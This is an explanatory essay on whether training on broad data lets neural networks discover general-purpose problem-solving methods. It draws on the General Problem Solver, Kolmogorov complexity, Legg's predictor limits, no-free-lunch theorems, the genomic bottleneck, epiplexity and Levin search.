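# Whether training on broad data lets a model discover general-purpose problem-solving methods

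## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A general-purpose method is a procedure that helps with many kinds of problem beyond those where a person or machine learned it. Examples include breaking a problem into parts, and checking a result and backtracking when it fails. Some researchers in artificial intelligence believe that a few such methods work across mathematics, science, programming and ordinary planning, and that a neural network will find them without instruction if its training data are varied enough. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them.

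Suppose developers train a model on algebra, computer code and logic puzzles. Hard problems in all three become easier when split into smaller steps, and the model learns to split them. Someone then asks it how much carbon dioxide comes from burning 44 grams of propane. The model writes out the reaction, converts the grams of propane into a number of molecules, multiplies by three because each propane molecule yields three of carbon dioxide, and converts back to get 132 grams. If it learned this method from the algebra, code and puzzles, the example illustrates the claim that training on broad data lets a model discover general-purpose problem-solving methods.

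The answer also required knowing the formula of propane and the weights of the atoms. No amount of puzzle training supplies those facts, but the claim is only about the procedure. A model can fail at chemistry because it lacks either the procedure or the facts, and a test score alone isn't enough to tell which.

A method also differs from a solution found by a long search. A program that tries millions of routes through a maze ends up with one route and has to start over in the next maze. *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022) illustrates a rule that helps in many mazes: ignore the walls, measure the straight-line distance to the exit, and explore first in the directions that shorten it. This rule is an instance of a broader procedure, which is to drop most of a problem's constraints, solve the easier problem, and use its solution as a guide to the full one. A busy person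 can use the same procedure to plan a trip to the grocery store, by finding a free hour first and then choosing the shop. A model may already hold a procedure like this in its weights and still search for hours to find a new solution to a particular problem.

### A general method written by hand

The idea that one short procedure could serve many fields is almost as old as AI. Simon (1997), in *Allen Newell*, a memoir of his longtime collaborator, traces it to the summer of 1957, when the two studied the record of one person thinking aloud while working on logic problems. From that record they extracted *means-ends analysis*. The solver compares the present situation with the goal, finds a difference, recalls an action that tends to reduce that kind of difference, applies it, and repeats the cycle. Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw built a program, the General Problem Solver, around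 this cycle.

Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *In Pursuit of Mind*, illustrate how it works with a journey from a university in Pittsburgh to an office in California. The largest difference between the start and the goal is a distance of more than 2,000 miles, so the solver selects a commercial flight. It cannot board yet because it is not at the airport and has no ticket. The solver treats each obstacle as a new problem and applies the same procedure it used on the whole journey.

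The General Problem Solver handled problems in several domains, but for each one a programmer had to specify the possible situations, the available actions, and which actions reduced which differences. In the travel example, somebody has already decided that location, tickets and money matter. Laird and Rosenbloom regard that decision as a key insight in solving any problem, and the program never addressed it directly. Simon adds that later work let the program build some of its own actions from simpler ones and learn which were relevant. The program also tended to pursue subgoals within subgoals, with no way for the higher levels to regain control. It is good evidence that a compact procedure can work in more than one field. But the procedure may be the easy part, because a network that solves problems unaided must also learn to formulate them.

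### From writing methods to discovering them

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) describes most AI research as a manual approach, in which researchers look for the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and assume that somebody will eventually fit them together. Clune lists dozens of candidate blocks, including planning and causal reasoning, and doubts that people will find and combine them all soon. The alternative is an *AI-generating algorithm*, which would learn as much as possible automatically. It would learn the network's structure and the learning procedure, and generate the training tasks.

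The argument draws partly on the history of computer vision. Researchers first tried to program whole systems by hand, then designed only the visual features by hand and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012 they let networks learn everything, which worked better. The argument also draws on biology. Evolution is a simple process that produced human minds, so at least one algorithm of this sort has worked.

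Neither argument establishes how much computation discovery takes, though Clune concedes that evolution consumed "unfathomable amounts of computation". The vision example supports the claim only by analogy, because learning to detect edges and textures is different from learning how to attack an unfamiliar problem.

A year later, the writer Gwern proposed a simpler approach in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). He argued that researchers can keep the network and the learning rule fixed and fairly plain, and that a large enough network will learn general problem-solving methods if it is trained with enough computation on varied data.

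### How a model trains

*Pretraining* is the first and largest phase of training. The model receives a stretch of text, predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and compares its prediction with what follows. An algorithm called gradient descent then changes every weight slightly, in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a *base model*.

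Gwern describes the stages of learning in bits per character, a measure of how much uncertainty about the next character remains. Random guessing gives 8 bits. Learning how often each letter and space occurs lowers the figure to about 5, and learning words and punctuation lowers it to between 3 and 4. At around 2 bits the sentences start to make sense, and people reach roughly 0.7. The errors that need reasoning to fix are in the last stretch and are tiny on this scale, so training on ordinary text encourages reasoning, but much less than it encourages correct spelling. For example, a model that always picks the right pronoun for a named person improves by less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses.

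In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers continue training the model on a smaller collection of solutions that people or other models have written. The model still predicts the next token, but these solutions show a method, and the model learns to imitate it.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* trains a model without showing it worked solutions. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and an automatic check marks each one, for instance by comparing the final number with the known answer or by running the code against tests. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. The model can reach the answer by any method, including one that no person demonstrated. But if every attempt fails, a simple right-or-wrong check gives training nothing to reinforce.

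Researchers often report the results as *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of *k* attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 2%, a hundred attempts include a success about 87% of the time. Training that raises *p* from 2% to 60% makes the model much more useful, but the model may not have discovered anything new and may only be doing more often what it could already do occasionally.

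With *in-context learning*, a model picks up a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalled an early case in an interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026). He said that a model given a list of house prices and floor areas continued the pattern by doing a rough linear regression, though it had never seen that exact list.

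A problem is *out of distribution* when it differs in kind or difficulty from the training examples. Ten-digit sums are out of distribution for a model trained only on three-digit ones. It is harder to tell whether a problem is out of distribution for a model trained on much of the internet. Almost any base model has been trained on hundreds of questions like the propane one, even though that question would look new to someone who saw only the algebra, code and puzzles.

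### Why varied tasks might favour a general method

Gwern starts from the observation that networks take shortcuts. A network can probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a procedure for addition would take up, so memorising is easier when the set of sums is small. Internet text contains far too many sums for that. The table of memorised answers grows as examples accumulate, while the procedure stays the same size, so past some point the simplest way to predict the data is to learn addition. Gwern then applies the same reasoning to procedures. If the data contain many that differ slightly, learning each separately becomes wasteful, and a more generic procedure for picking up new tasks becomes the easiest solution.

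Gwern's main evidence was GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI announced in 2020. It could take up a new task from a few examples in its input, although its developers had trained it only to predict text. The ability to adapt had appeared without anyone designing it in. This does not show that Gwern's account of what happens inside the network is right, and Gwern offered that account as a suggestion. The essay also lists ways the idea might have failed. There might not have been enough text in the world for the model to pick up the faint signal of reasoning, or the model might have kept absorbing facts and never got further.

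johnswentworth applies the same reasoning directly to problem solving. Training favours compact solutions, the argument runs, because a procedure that uses fewer weights leaves the others free to vary, and so more settings of the network implement it. Varied problems demand breadth. A system under both pressures should end up with a few general pieces in place of many special ones. Splitting a problem into subproblems has a particular advantage here, since one procedure can handle the whole and each of the parts, much as the General Problem Solver did.

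The compactness step is disputable. Ivan Vendrov, commenting on johnswentworth's post, replied that common training methods favour weights of small magnitude, which is not obviously the same as favouring short programs. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, had preliminary mathematics hinting that the two might be roughly the same. If they are not, training on varied data still rewards breadth, but there is much less reason to expect that breadth to come from a *few* pieces.

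Amodei expects reinforcement learning to repeat the history of pretraining. He told Patel that GPT-1, which trained on a narrow body of fiction, generalised poorly to other kinds of text, and that models began to generalise with GPT-2, which trained on a broad sample of the web. Reinforcement learning began with mathematics contests, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks. On this account, developers add tasks until the model generalises beyond them, rather than trying to cover every skill.

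### The case for many narrow skills

The rival view is that a model learns a vast number of narrow skills, which together look general because people mostly test the model on problems that resemble its training data. This is plausible, since a large network has room for many specialized procedures. These often work better than a general method because they can exploit features of their own field that a general method has to ignore.

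The early history of AI gives the view some support. In the 1960s, a program called Heuristic DENDRAL worked out the structure of organic molecules from measurements of their fragments. In *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference* (1969), its designers, Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, attributed its power largely to the amount of chemistry they had put into it. A 1987 paper that Feigenbaum co-wrote developed this into the principle that only a small portion of knowledge generalises across domains without losing most of its power, and that someone who learns only the general methods will face searches too wide to finish. If that is right, a model could have the method of splitting problems but gain little from it in an unfamiliar field.

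Critics of current training methods make a related complaint. In a possible paraphrase of the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton, Patel suggested to Amodei that a system with the core of human learning would not need purpose-built training environments to learn Excel or a web browser. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in the interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". CTech reports that Sutskever compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and excels at that and little else.

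These complaints conflate how much training a system needs with how general the result is. Amodei grants that models read trillions of tokens and people do not, and calls this difference a genuine puzzle. He answers that pretraining falls somewhere between human learning and human evolution, which also took a lot of time and resources. A search that takes that much can still end in a general method. The student comparison is a stronger objection because it concerns what the practice produced.

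The two views predict much the same scores on familiar problems, but they differ on how well a model will handle a field it has hardly seen and how much training it will need there. A model with a general method should mainly need to learn the new field's facts, while one with a collection of skills will need a good deal of practice in each field. A model might also combine the two, using a general method to break problems into parts and field-specific tricks to solve each part.

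### Three assumptions

The claim depends on three assumptions: general methods are short, training can find them with a feasible amount of computation, and they transfer to fields other than the ones where the model learned them. These assumptions are related in practice, since a longer method is usually also harder to find, but it helps to imagine each one failing while the others hold.

The argument from compactness would fail if general methods were long. "Split the problem into parts" is a short sentence, but knowing *where* to split might take a hundred thousand separate hints. The general method would then be no smaller than the narrow skills it was meant to replace. A network might still learn it, and it might still work everywhere, but the learning would be gradual and would require a large model and a lot of data. The shortest possible length of a method is its Kolmogorov complexity,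 defined as the length of the shortest program that produces a given object.

A method can also be short and almost impossible to find. A forty-digit password fits on one line, but if a wrong guess gives no clue to the right one, there are 10^40 possibilities to try. Gradient descent works by small improvements, so it can find a method only if part of the method is already useful. Otherwise, models will have the method only where people supplied it. People have written down many problem-solving methods. The mathematician George Polya published *How to Solve It*, a popular guide to the art of discovery, in 1945, and the web is full of worked solutions in the same spirit. A model that learned from such text to split problems into parts could be very capable and quite general without having discovered anything.

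If transfer fails, the model learns to split algebra problems into parts but does so only when a problem looks like algebra. Scores rise in every field developers train on, but not in others. Progress is then concentrated where answers are easy to check automatically, mainly in mathematics and code, and a system could outdo every living mathematician yet plan a mission to Mars badly. Amodei told Patel that his remaining long-run doubt concerned tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning that kind of mission or writing a novel. He also said that Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, though he gave no figures.

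## How much information a general method contains

The argument that training favours general methods because they are compact requires a measure of length. One such measure is Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. The programs must all be written in the same fixed language.

The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and the complexity of a method is the length of the shortest program that behaves in the same way. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a one-line program prints it. The record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because it has no pattern that would let a program store it in fewer. Most strings are like the coin flips, because at most one in 512 can be printed by a program ten or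 more bits shorter than the string itself.

Switching to another programming language changes *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. But nobody can calculate *K* in general, because checking whether a shorter program does the same job requires running it, and some programs run forever, with no general way to tell which. A short program that works therefore proves that a method is short, but a method may still be short even if nobody has found such a program.

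### An ideal predictor that no computer can run

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff worked out how an ideal learner would use short programs. *Solomonoff induction* considers every program that could have generated the data so far, gives each a weight of 2^−*ℓ*, where *ℓ* is its length in bits, and predicts the next symbol by a weighted vote. Suppose the data are 010101. One program prints the alternation forever. Another switches to all ones after the hundredth symbol, which takes 20 more bits to encode. The second program's weight is therefore about a million times smaller, so it hardly affects the vote. If the switch happens, the learner discards the first program at its first mistake.

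The procedure quickly learns to make the best possible predictions for any sequence that a program can generate. Its description fits in a paragraph, but no computer can carry it out, because some of the programs run forever without producing another symbol and no procedure can identify them all. A computer can approximate the procedure by running more programs for longer, but there is no way to determine how close the approximation is. A short description of an ideal learner is therefore not evidence that a short, working learner exists.

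### Legg's limit on short predictors

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether a predictor that a computer *can* run might be nearly as powerful and still short. Legg allowed it unlimited time and data, and counted a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes on it. The answer is a theorem about any computable predictor *p* and any number *n*:

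If *p* learns every computable sequence *ω* with *K*(*ω*) ≤ *n*, then *K*(*p*) > *n* − *c*.

Here *c* is a constant that does not depend on *n* or *p*. A predictor that can learn everything of complexity *n* must have a complexity of at least *n*, up to that constant.

The proof uses the predictor *p* to build a sequence that *p* gets wrong at every step. Each symbol is the opposite of what *p* predicts from the symbols before it. A program that generates this sequence needs only a copy of *p* and some fixed instructions for flipping its predictions, so the sequence has a complexity of at most *K*(*p*) + *c*. If *p* learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, this sequence must have a complexity greater than *n*, so *K*(*p*) + *c* > *n*.

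Legg showed that the limit is almost exact by constructing a predictor that learns every sequence up to complexity *n* and is about *n* + 2 log₂ *n* bits long, plus a constant. For *n* = 1,000, that is about 1,020 bits plus the constant.

Beyond a moderate size, nobody can prove that such a predictor works. Every consistent formal system has a number *m* such that, for any *n* above *m*, the system cannot prove that any particular program learns every sequence up to complexity *n*, although infinitely many programs do. If a proof existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs, stop at the first suitable one, and print the predictor it concerned. That predictor's complexity would then be only slightly greater than the number of bits needed to write down *n*, which contradicts the theorem. Legg puts *m* at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of language, the equivalent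 of 125 characters of text. The limit applies only to what mathematicians, human or machine, can prove. People can still build a predictor and test it, which is how they develop neural networks.

The theorem shows that no short program eventually learns to predict every simple sequence, but Legg proved that a short program can learn every sequence anyone is likely to encounter. A single predictor of fixed size learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, produces the *n*th symbol within 2^*n* steps. By the 300th symbol, that limit exceeds 10^90 steps, so the predictor learns every sequence that a physical computer could keep generating.

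This predictor works by brute force. After 50 symbols it runs about 2^51 programs for 2^51 steps each, or about 5 × 10^30 steps in total. Levin search divides running time among programs more efficiently, but this kind of search still takes a lot of computation. Legg also points out that the original limit returns if complexity includes running time, because flipping a predictor's answers takes almost no extra computation. Any predictor that is both short and fast will therefore fail on some sequence that a short program can generate nearly as fast.

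This result matters less than it sounds, because the sequences in the proof are constructed only to defeat one particular predictor. A method for chemistry and travel planning can be very useful without handling them. A method can also be much simpler than what it learns. For example, a short program that looks for repetition can learn to continue a random million-bit block that repeats forever, because it gets the block from the data.

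### General over which problems

The no-free-lunch theorems cover all possible problems at once, and seem to rule out general methods. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with a learner that predicts each morning, for three days, whether its oatmeal will be tasty, using only the record of earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible learners. Every learner makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three, and three errors in one. If the histories are equally likely, every learner therefore has an average error of one half, whether it expects tomorrow's breakfast to resemble today's or expects the opposite.

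The result depends on treating all histories as equally likely, which is the same as supposing that a fair coin toss decides each outcome. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They accept the weaker conclusion that a learner whose only input is data must have some *inductive bias*, a preference for certain patterns over others that fit the data equally well.

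The obvious candidate for the information a general method contains is a preference for simplicity. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that some learners beat others on average if simple problems are more likely than complex ones, though the algorithms it describes are computable only in the limit. In *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, Hernández-Orallo (2019) argues that general intelligence is an empty concept if every possible answer is equally likely, but that some systems can be better than others in general if short programs are more likely. Generality is always relative to a set of problems and the weight given to each. Hernández-Orallo adds that a system can raise its average on a large collection of tasks with tricks that each help on one group of tasks, so a high average doesn't establish generality even over the chosen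 set.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found evidence that real problems favour simplicity. They used trained networks to compress the correct answers in collections of images and tables, which would be impossible if the answers were random. They also turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, with one pixel per column, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks did well, although the tables had none of the spatial structure that these networks exploit.

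Language models showed a similar bias towards simplicity. The researchers generated number sequences from small arithmetic formulas, such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15, and measured the probability that GPT-3 assigned to each. The probability fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula that produces the sequence, and the bias was stronger in larger versions of the model. Even untrained GPT-2 networks, with random weights, were more likely to produce simple strings. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, 2024) qualifies this finding. It reports that the bias depends on components that designers choose, including a common type of artificial neuron called a ReLU, and is not inherent in neural networks.

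The mathematics also explains why a short solution is worth having. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, a rule that a network has learned from *n* examples satisfies

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √[(*K* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*],

where *K* is the complexity of the rule. A rule of 10,000 bits learned from a million examples will, with 99% confidence, do at most about 6 percentage points worse on new ones. With only 10,000 examples the allowance is 59 points, and the guarantee is nearly worthless. But "new examples" here means examples from the same source as the old ones. The formula gives no assurance about a rule that a model learned in algebra and applies in chemistry.

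The experiments have a similar gap because Goldblum and colleagues trained a separate network on each table. They found one *learner* that suits many problems, but each network may have learned a different solution, since two datasets can both be simple in different ways. Goldblum and colleagues also note that standard language models perform a limited amount of computation on each input, which prevents them from implementing many short algorithms that would generalise well. Writing out intermediate steps gives a model more computation, though it can still work with only a finite amount of text.

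### What fits in a genome

Human brains are another source of evidence, because they solve general problems and grow from a genome of known size. In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen warns against ruling out a simple explanation of intelligence merely because brains seem complicated. A few rules of quantum mechanics explain the periodic table and, through it, a vast range of chemicals, and natural selection explains the diversity of living things.

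The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and so holds two bits, which gives a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) compares this capacity with the information needed to specify the brain's wiring. If the brain has 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections from each, it has 10^14 connections. Identifying the target of a connection takes about 37 bits, enough to give every neuron its own number, so a full list would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits. Even if the genome held only this list, it would have room for about one connection in 600,000.

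The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of every possible connection among them takes about 90,000 bits. Its genome could hold that table some 2,000 times over. The human genome is too small to list the human brain's connections, so it must instead contain rules for growing them. Zador calls this constraint the *genomic bottleneck*. If a tenth of the genome concerns the brain, those rules take up at most 75 megabytes. The weights of GPT-3, at two bytes each, take up 350 gigabytes.

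These figures leave out the cell that reads the genome, much as the length of a program leaves out the computer. A more serious problem is that the genome may encode a learner but none of the methods. People learn many of their methods, such as how to check a proof, from schools, books and years of practice, so those methods don't have to fit into the genome's 750 megabytes.

The description of a learning system can be short. Goldblum and colleagues cite an image-recognition network, close to the best of its time, whose design takes up 280 characters of code, not counting the software library that runs it. For the learning algorithms themselves, a commenter on the 2018 post *Brains and backprop* guessed that twenty good graduate students from 1990 would probably come close to the AI of 2017 within three years if they had that year's hardware, software tools and data and could ask one yes-or-no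 question a month. They would receive 36 bits of advice and do 60 person-years of work. In both cases, however, the short description covers a system that cannot solve anything until it has been trained.

Zador doubts that an all-purpose learner explains much of animal behaviour. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own. On this view, the genome holds many specific abilities in compressed form, along with a structure that speeds up certain kinds of learning. But Zador also notes that modern humans evolved within a few hundred thousand years, and suggests that language and reasoning may be fairly easy to add to a brain that already has the right foundation. If so, the part of the genome that accounts for the difference between human reasoning and a mouse's abilities could be much smaller than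 the whole.

Zador later worked with Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) to test what a bottleneck does to a network. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* describes how they used a small network as an artificial genome for a much larger one. The small network took the labels of two neurons and produced the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair generated all the larger network's weights. The researchers alternated between training the large network on a task and fitting the small one to the result. A genome of about 2,000 parameters generated a network of 636,000 parameters that recognised 94% of handwritten digits correctly before any training of its own. A network trained in the ordinary way recognised about 98%.

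On a set of small photographs, networks that began from a compressed genome started at a higher score but then improved along the same curve as ordinary ones, so compression did not make them better learners. A small genome also did not guarantee a general skill. The genome for digits gave no advantage in recognising clothing and slowed learning slightly. A genome from the photographs, 92 times smaller than the network it generated, helped with house numbers as much as copying all the original weights did. The researchers suspect that the digits were too easy to require any general knowledge of images, in which case the breadth of the compressed skill depended on the training data.

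### The cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, has applied the idea of a compact problem solver to language models. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, he described a *cognitive core*, a model without most of the factual knowledge that current models absorb. Global Advisors quotes him as calling it an entity "stripped from knowledge" that still contains the algorithms and strategies of problem solving. Gawronsky's *The Arrival of the Cognitive Core* quotes his forecast from the interview that in 20 years a model of about a billion parameters could think well, recognise when it did not know a fact, and look it up. At two bytes per parameter, that model would occupy 2 gigabytes, within a factor of three of the human genome, though there is no biological reason to expect the two sizes to match.

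The conjecture assumes that developers can remove facts and leave methods intact. The blogger Sean Goedecke doubts this because a model may store a technique partly as examples of its use, so that removing the examples also removes the technique. He also cites interpretability research at Anthropic in which a question about dogs activated only a pattern for dogs in a small model, while a large model also had recognisable patterns for "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning depends on such broad concepts, and small models lack the capacity for them, a billion parameters may not be enough.

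Looking things up helps a model only if it can identify what to look up. In the propane problem, a model can search for the formula of propane or the atomic weight of carbon. But a model that hasn't learned that reactions combine molecules in fixed proportions has no reason to search for either. Some knowledge that seems removable is therefore needed to set up the problem, which programmers had to do for the General Problem Solver. A small core could still work if it contained those concepts and left only the details to a reference book. The conjecture then depends on how many such concepts there are, which no one has counted.

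### What short rules can teach a limited learner

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, however long that program takes to run. It therefore doesn't measure how hard it is to work out what a short program will produce. Someone who understands natural selection, for example, still can't work out from it that there will be elephants. Another example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the training algorithm are both short, and running them produces the network, so by this measure the network contains almost no information beyond them. Yet its weights take up megabytes and encode a great deal about openings, tactics and the value of the pieces.

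Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure for learners with limited computing power. Let *X* be the data and *T* a limit on running time. Among all programs *P* that assign probabilities to the data within that time, let *P\** be the one that minimises

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to write down the data with the program's help. For the best program, *P\**, the first term is the *epiplexity* of the data, *S_T*(*X*) = |*P\**|, and the second is the *time-bounded entropy*, *H_T*(*X*) = E[log₂ 1/*P\**(*X*)].

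Suppose a file takes a million bits to store. A 100-bit program reduces the rest of the description to 900,000 bits, and a 50,000-bit program reduces it to 600,000. The longer program gives the smaller total, 650,000 bits rather than 900,100. If no other program does better, the file has 50,000 bits of learnable structure, or epiplexity, and 600,000 bits that seem random to this learner. Coin flips have almost no epiplexity because no program helps describe them, and a repeating pattern has almost none because a tiny program is enough. For a neural network, Finzi and colleagues roughly estimate epiplexity as the area between the curve of prediction error and its final level, which anyone with a record of the training run can calculate.

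They use the measure to resolve three apparent paradoxes. In classical information theory, a fixed procedure cannot add information to the data it works on. To test this with a limited learner, they trained language models on elementary cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and its neighbours'. The models saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. They were tested on three rules, each of which fits in eight bits. The models quickly learned everything under rule 15 and learned nothing under rule 30. Under rule 54 they kept improving slowly and learned a lot of structure.

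The second paradox concerns the order of data, which in the classical theory does not affect the total information. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games that listed the moves and then the final position, and on the same games with the final position first. The final position follows mechanically from the moves, but working out the moves from the position requires some understanding of how games unfold. The data with the position first had higher epiplexity, and models trained on it later judged more accurately which side was ahead, though they did no better at chess puzzles. They caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, not whether that structure is useful for another task.

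The third is the belief that a model can at best reproduce the process that generated its data. They quote Ilya Sutskever's example of a detective novel, in which predicting the murderer's name requires working out who did it, whereas the author could simply choose a culprit and then plant the clues. In an experiment on the same principle, a program generated sequences of symbols from a table of probabilities and showed the model only part of the table. The model learned to use the visible entries and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. The program itself contained no estimation procedure, so the model had found a method that the source of its data lacked.

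Conway's Game of Life is a similar example on a larger scale. A simple rule turns the cells of a grid on and off, producing recognisable objects such as *gliders*, which travel across the grid. An observer with enough computing power can apply the rule repeatedly, but one with less can predict further ahead by learning the kinds of object, their speeds and the results of their collisions. This takes a much longer program than the rule. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of this effect. Their general theorem is also weak, since it relies on a standard cryptographic assumption and guarantees only that some data exist whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size.

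They did observe the effect with rule 54. As models were given more computation, those that predicted the final row directly learned more structure, probably in the form of more kinds of moving pattern and collision. Past a certain threshold, models that worked through the intermediate rows did better, and the epiplexity suddenly dropped, probably because these models had found the short rule and were applying it. The researchers consider such a drop unusual, and expect more computation to reveal more structure in most natural data. But the experiment complicates the argument from compactness. The shortest solution was also the most general, since the rule works on every row. Below the threshold, however, models did not have enough computation to run the rule, and the better ones used a longer and less exact collection of patterns.

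## What it costs to find a method

Rule 54 can be written in eight bits, yet models apparently needed a lot of computation to find it. A method's length is a poor guide to its *search cost*, the computation and data a learner uses before it has a working method. Search cost also depends on how the learner searches.

### Levin search

The simplest way to find a program is to try them all, from the shortest upwards. This fails because some programs run forever, and the search gets stuck on the first of them. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a remedy, which gives every program a limited share of the time and gives short programs the largest shares. Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, sets it out as a loop:

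1. Start with a time budget *T* of one step.
2. Give each program of *ℓ* bits at most 2^−*ℓ* × *T* steps, which must cover both running it and checking its answer.
3. If no program has solved the problem, double *T* and repeat.

When *T* reaches 2^20, for example, a 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps and a 20-bit program gets one.

Suppose that a program of *ℓ* bits solves the problem, and that running it and checking its answer takes *t* steps. The search succeeds by the first round in which

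2^−*ℓ* × *T* ≥ *t*, or equivalently *T* ≥ 2^*ℓ* × *t*.

Because *T* doubles each time, the budget in that round is less than 2 × 2^*ℓ* × *t*. If programs are written so that none is the beginning of another, their shares add up to at most one, so no round exceeds its budget. All the earlier rounds together take less time than the last one, so the total is less than 4 × 2^*ℓ* × *t*. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a version that removes the factor of 4 by running all the programs in parallel.

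Adding one bit to a program's length increases the search time as much as doubling the program's running time. A 30-bit program that takes a million steps therefore takes about as long to find as a 50-bit program that takes one step. The search also needs a quick way to check answers, because most programs produce useless output. It suits solving a maze, where anyone can check a proposed route by following it, much better than writing a novel.

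For any one type of problem, the factor 2^*ℓ* stays the same as the problem grows, so in theory Levin search is as fast as the best program, up to a constant. In practice the constant matters. A 500-bit program is only about 63 characters long, but its factor of 2^500 is far greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe. According to Schmidhuber, Levin himself considered a number that large infinite for practical purposes.

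Hutter found a way to avoid multiplying by 2^*ℓ*. Hutter's algorithm takes a formal specification of a problem and spends a tenth of its time listing proofs, looking for any that show that some program meets the specification within a stated time limit. It spends another tenth calculating those limits for the problem at hand, and the remaining 80% running whichever program has the lowest limit so far. If program *p* has the time limit *t_p*(*x*) on problem *x*, the total time is at most

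5 × *t_p*(*x*) + *d_p* × (time to calculate *t_p*(*x*)) + *c_p*.

When the limits on running time are quick to calculate and the problem is large enough, the algorithm takes only about five times as long as the fastest program that anyone could prove correct. But the constant *c_p* grows as 2 to the power of the proof's length, not the program's, so a 1,000-bit proof adds more than 2^1000 steps. Hutter also notes that the theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems, which include most problems people face outside mathematics.

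### Testing the parts separately

Suppose a method takes 40 bits to write down, and a computer can test a million candidates a second. Testing all 2^40 candidates (about 1.1 trillion) takes nearly 13 days. If the method consists of two 20-bit parts and the computer can test each part on its own, it needs only 2 × 2^20 tests (about 2.1 million), which take about two seconds.

Splitting a problem into parts shortens the search only when the solver has some way to judge the parts separately. If only the complete method gives any sign of success, the computer still has to try all 2^40 pairings of the two halves. By contrast, a lock that clicked at each correct digit would cut the search for a forty-digit password from 10^40 guesses to at most 400. In the propane problem, a student can check that the equation balances before calculating any weights.

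Transfer shortens the search even without separate tests. Suppose the computer already has one of the 20-bit parts from an earlier task, stored in a library of 16 parts. A four-bit label can identify it, so the new method takes 24 bits to write down instead of 40. Finding it takes 2^24 trials, or about 17 seconds. Each bit saved halves the number of trials, so a part that took a long time to find once can shorten the search in many later tasks.

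The saving shrinks as the library grows. With a million parts, each label takes 20 bits, as many as the part itself, unless the solver gives shorter labels to the parts it uses most. A few widely useful parts therefore help a searcher more than a large collection of narrow ones. This reason to value general-purpose methods is separate from the argument that they take up less space.

### A solver that reused its own code

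Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver puts this idea into practice. It works through a series of tasks and stores each program that succeeds. It spends half its time extending the latest successful program and half trying new programs from scratch. A new program can call, copy or edit the stored code. It can also make certain instructions more likely to appear in the rest of the program, which changes the search while it is running.

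The main test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, with a third peg as a spare. A larger disk can never go on a smaller one. Solving the puzzle with thirty disks takes more than a billion moves, but the procedure is short: move all the disks except the largest to the spare peg, move the largest to the target peg, and move the rest on top of it. The same procedure works for each smaller stack. A program got no credit until every disk was in place.

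After a week on a personal computer, the system had not solved the puzzle for more than three disks. Schmidhuber then had it start with an easier series of tasks, writing *n* ones followed by *n* twos for every *n* up to 30. For the first five sizes, it mostly extended a clumsy program. At the sixth, it found a five-instruction program that worked for every size by building a procedure that calls itself. The search had taken about seven hours, and the other 24 sizes took 20 milliseconds.

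When the system moved on to the Towers of Hanoi, it found a general solution of ten instructions within two to three days. Solving all 60 tasks, including the one with 30 disks, took about four days and 94 billion tested program beginnings.

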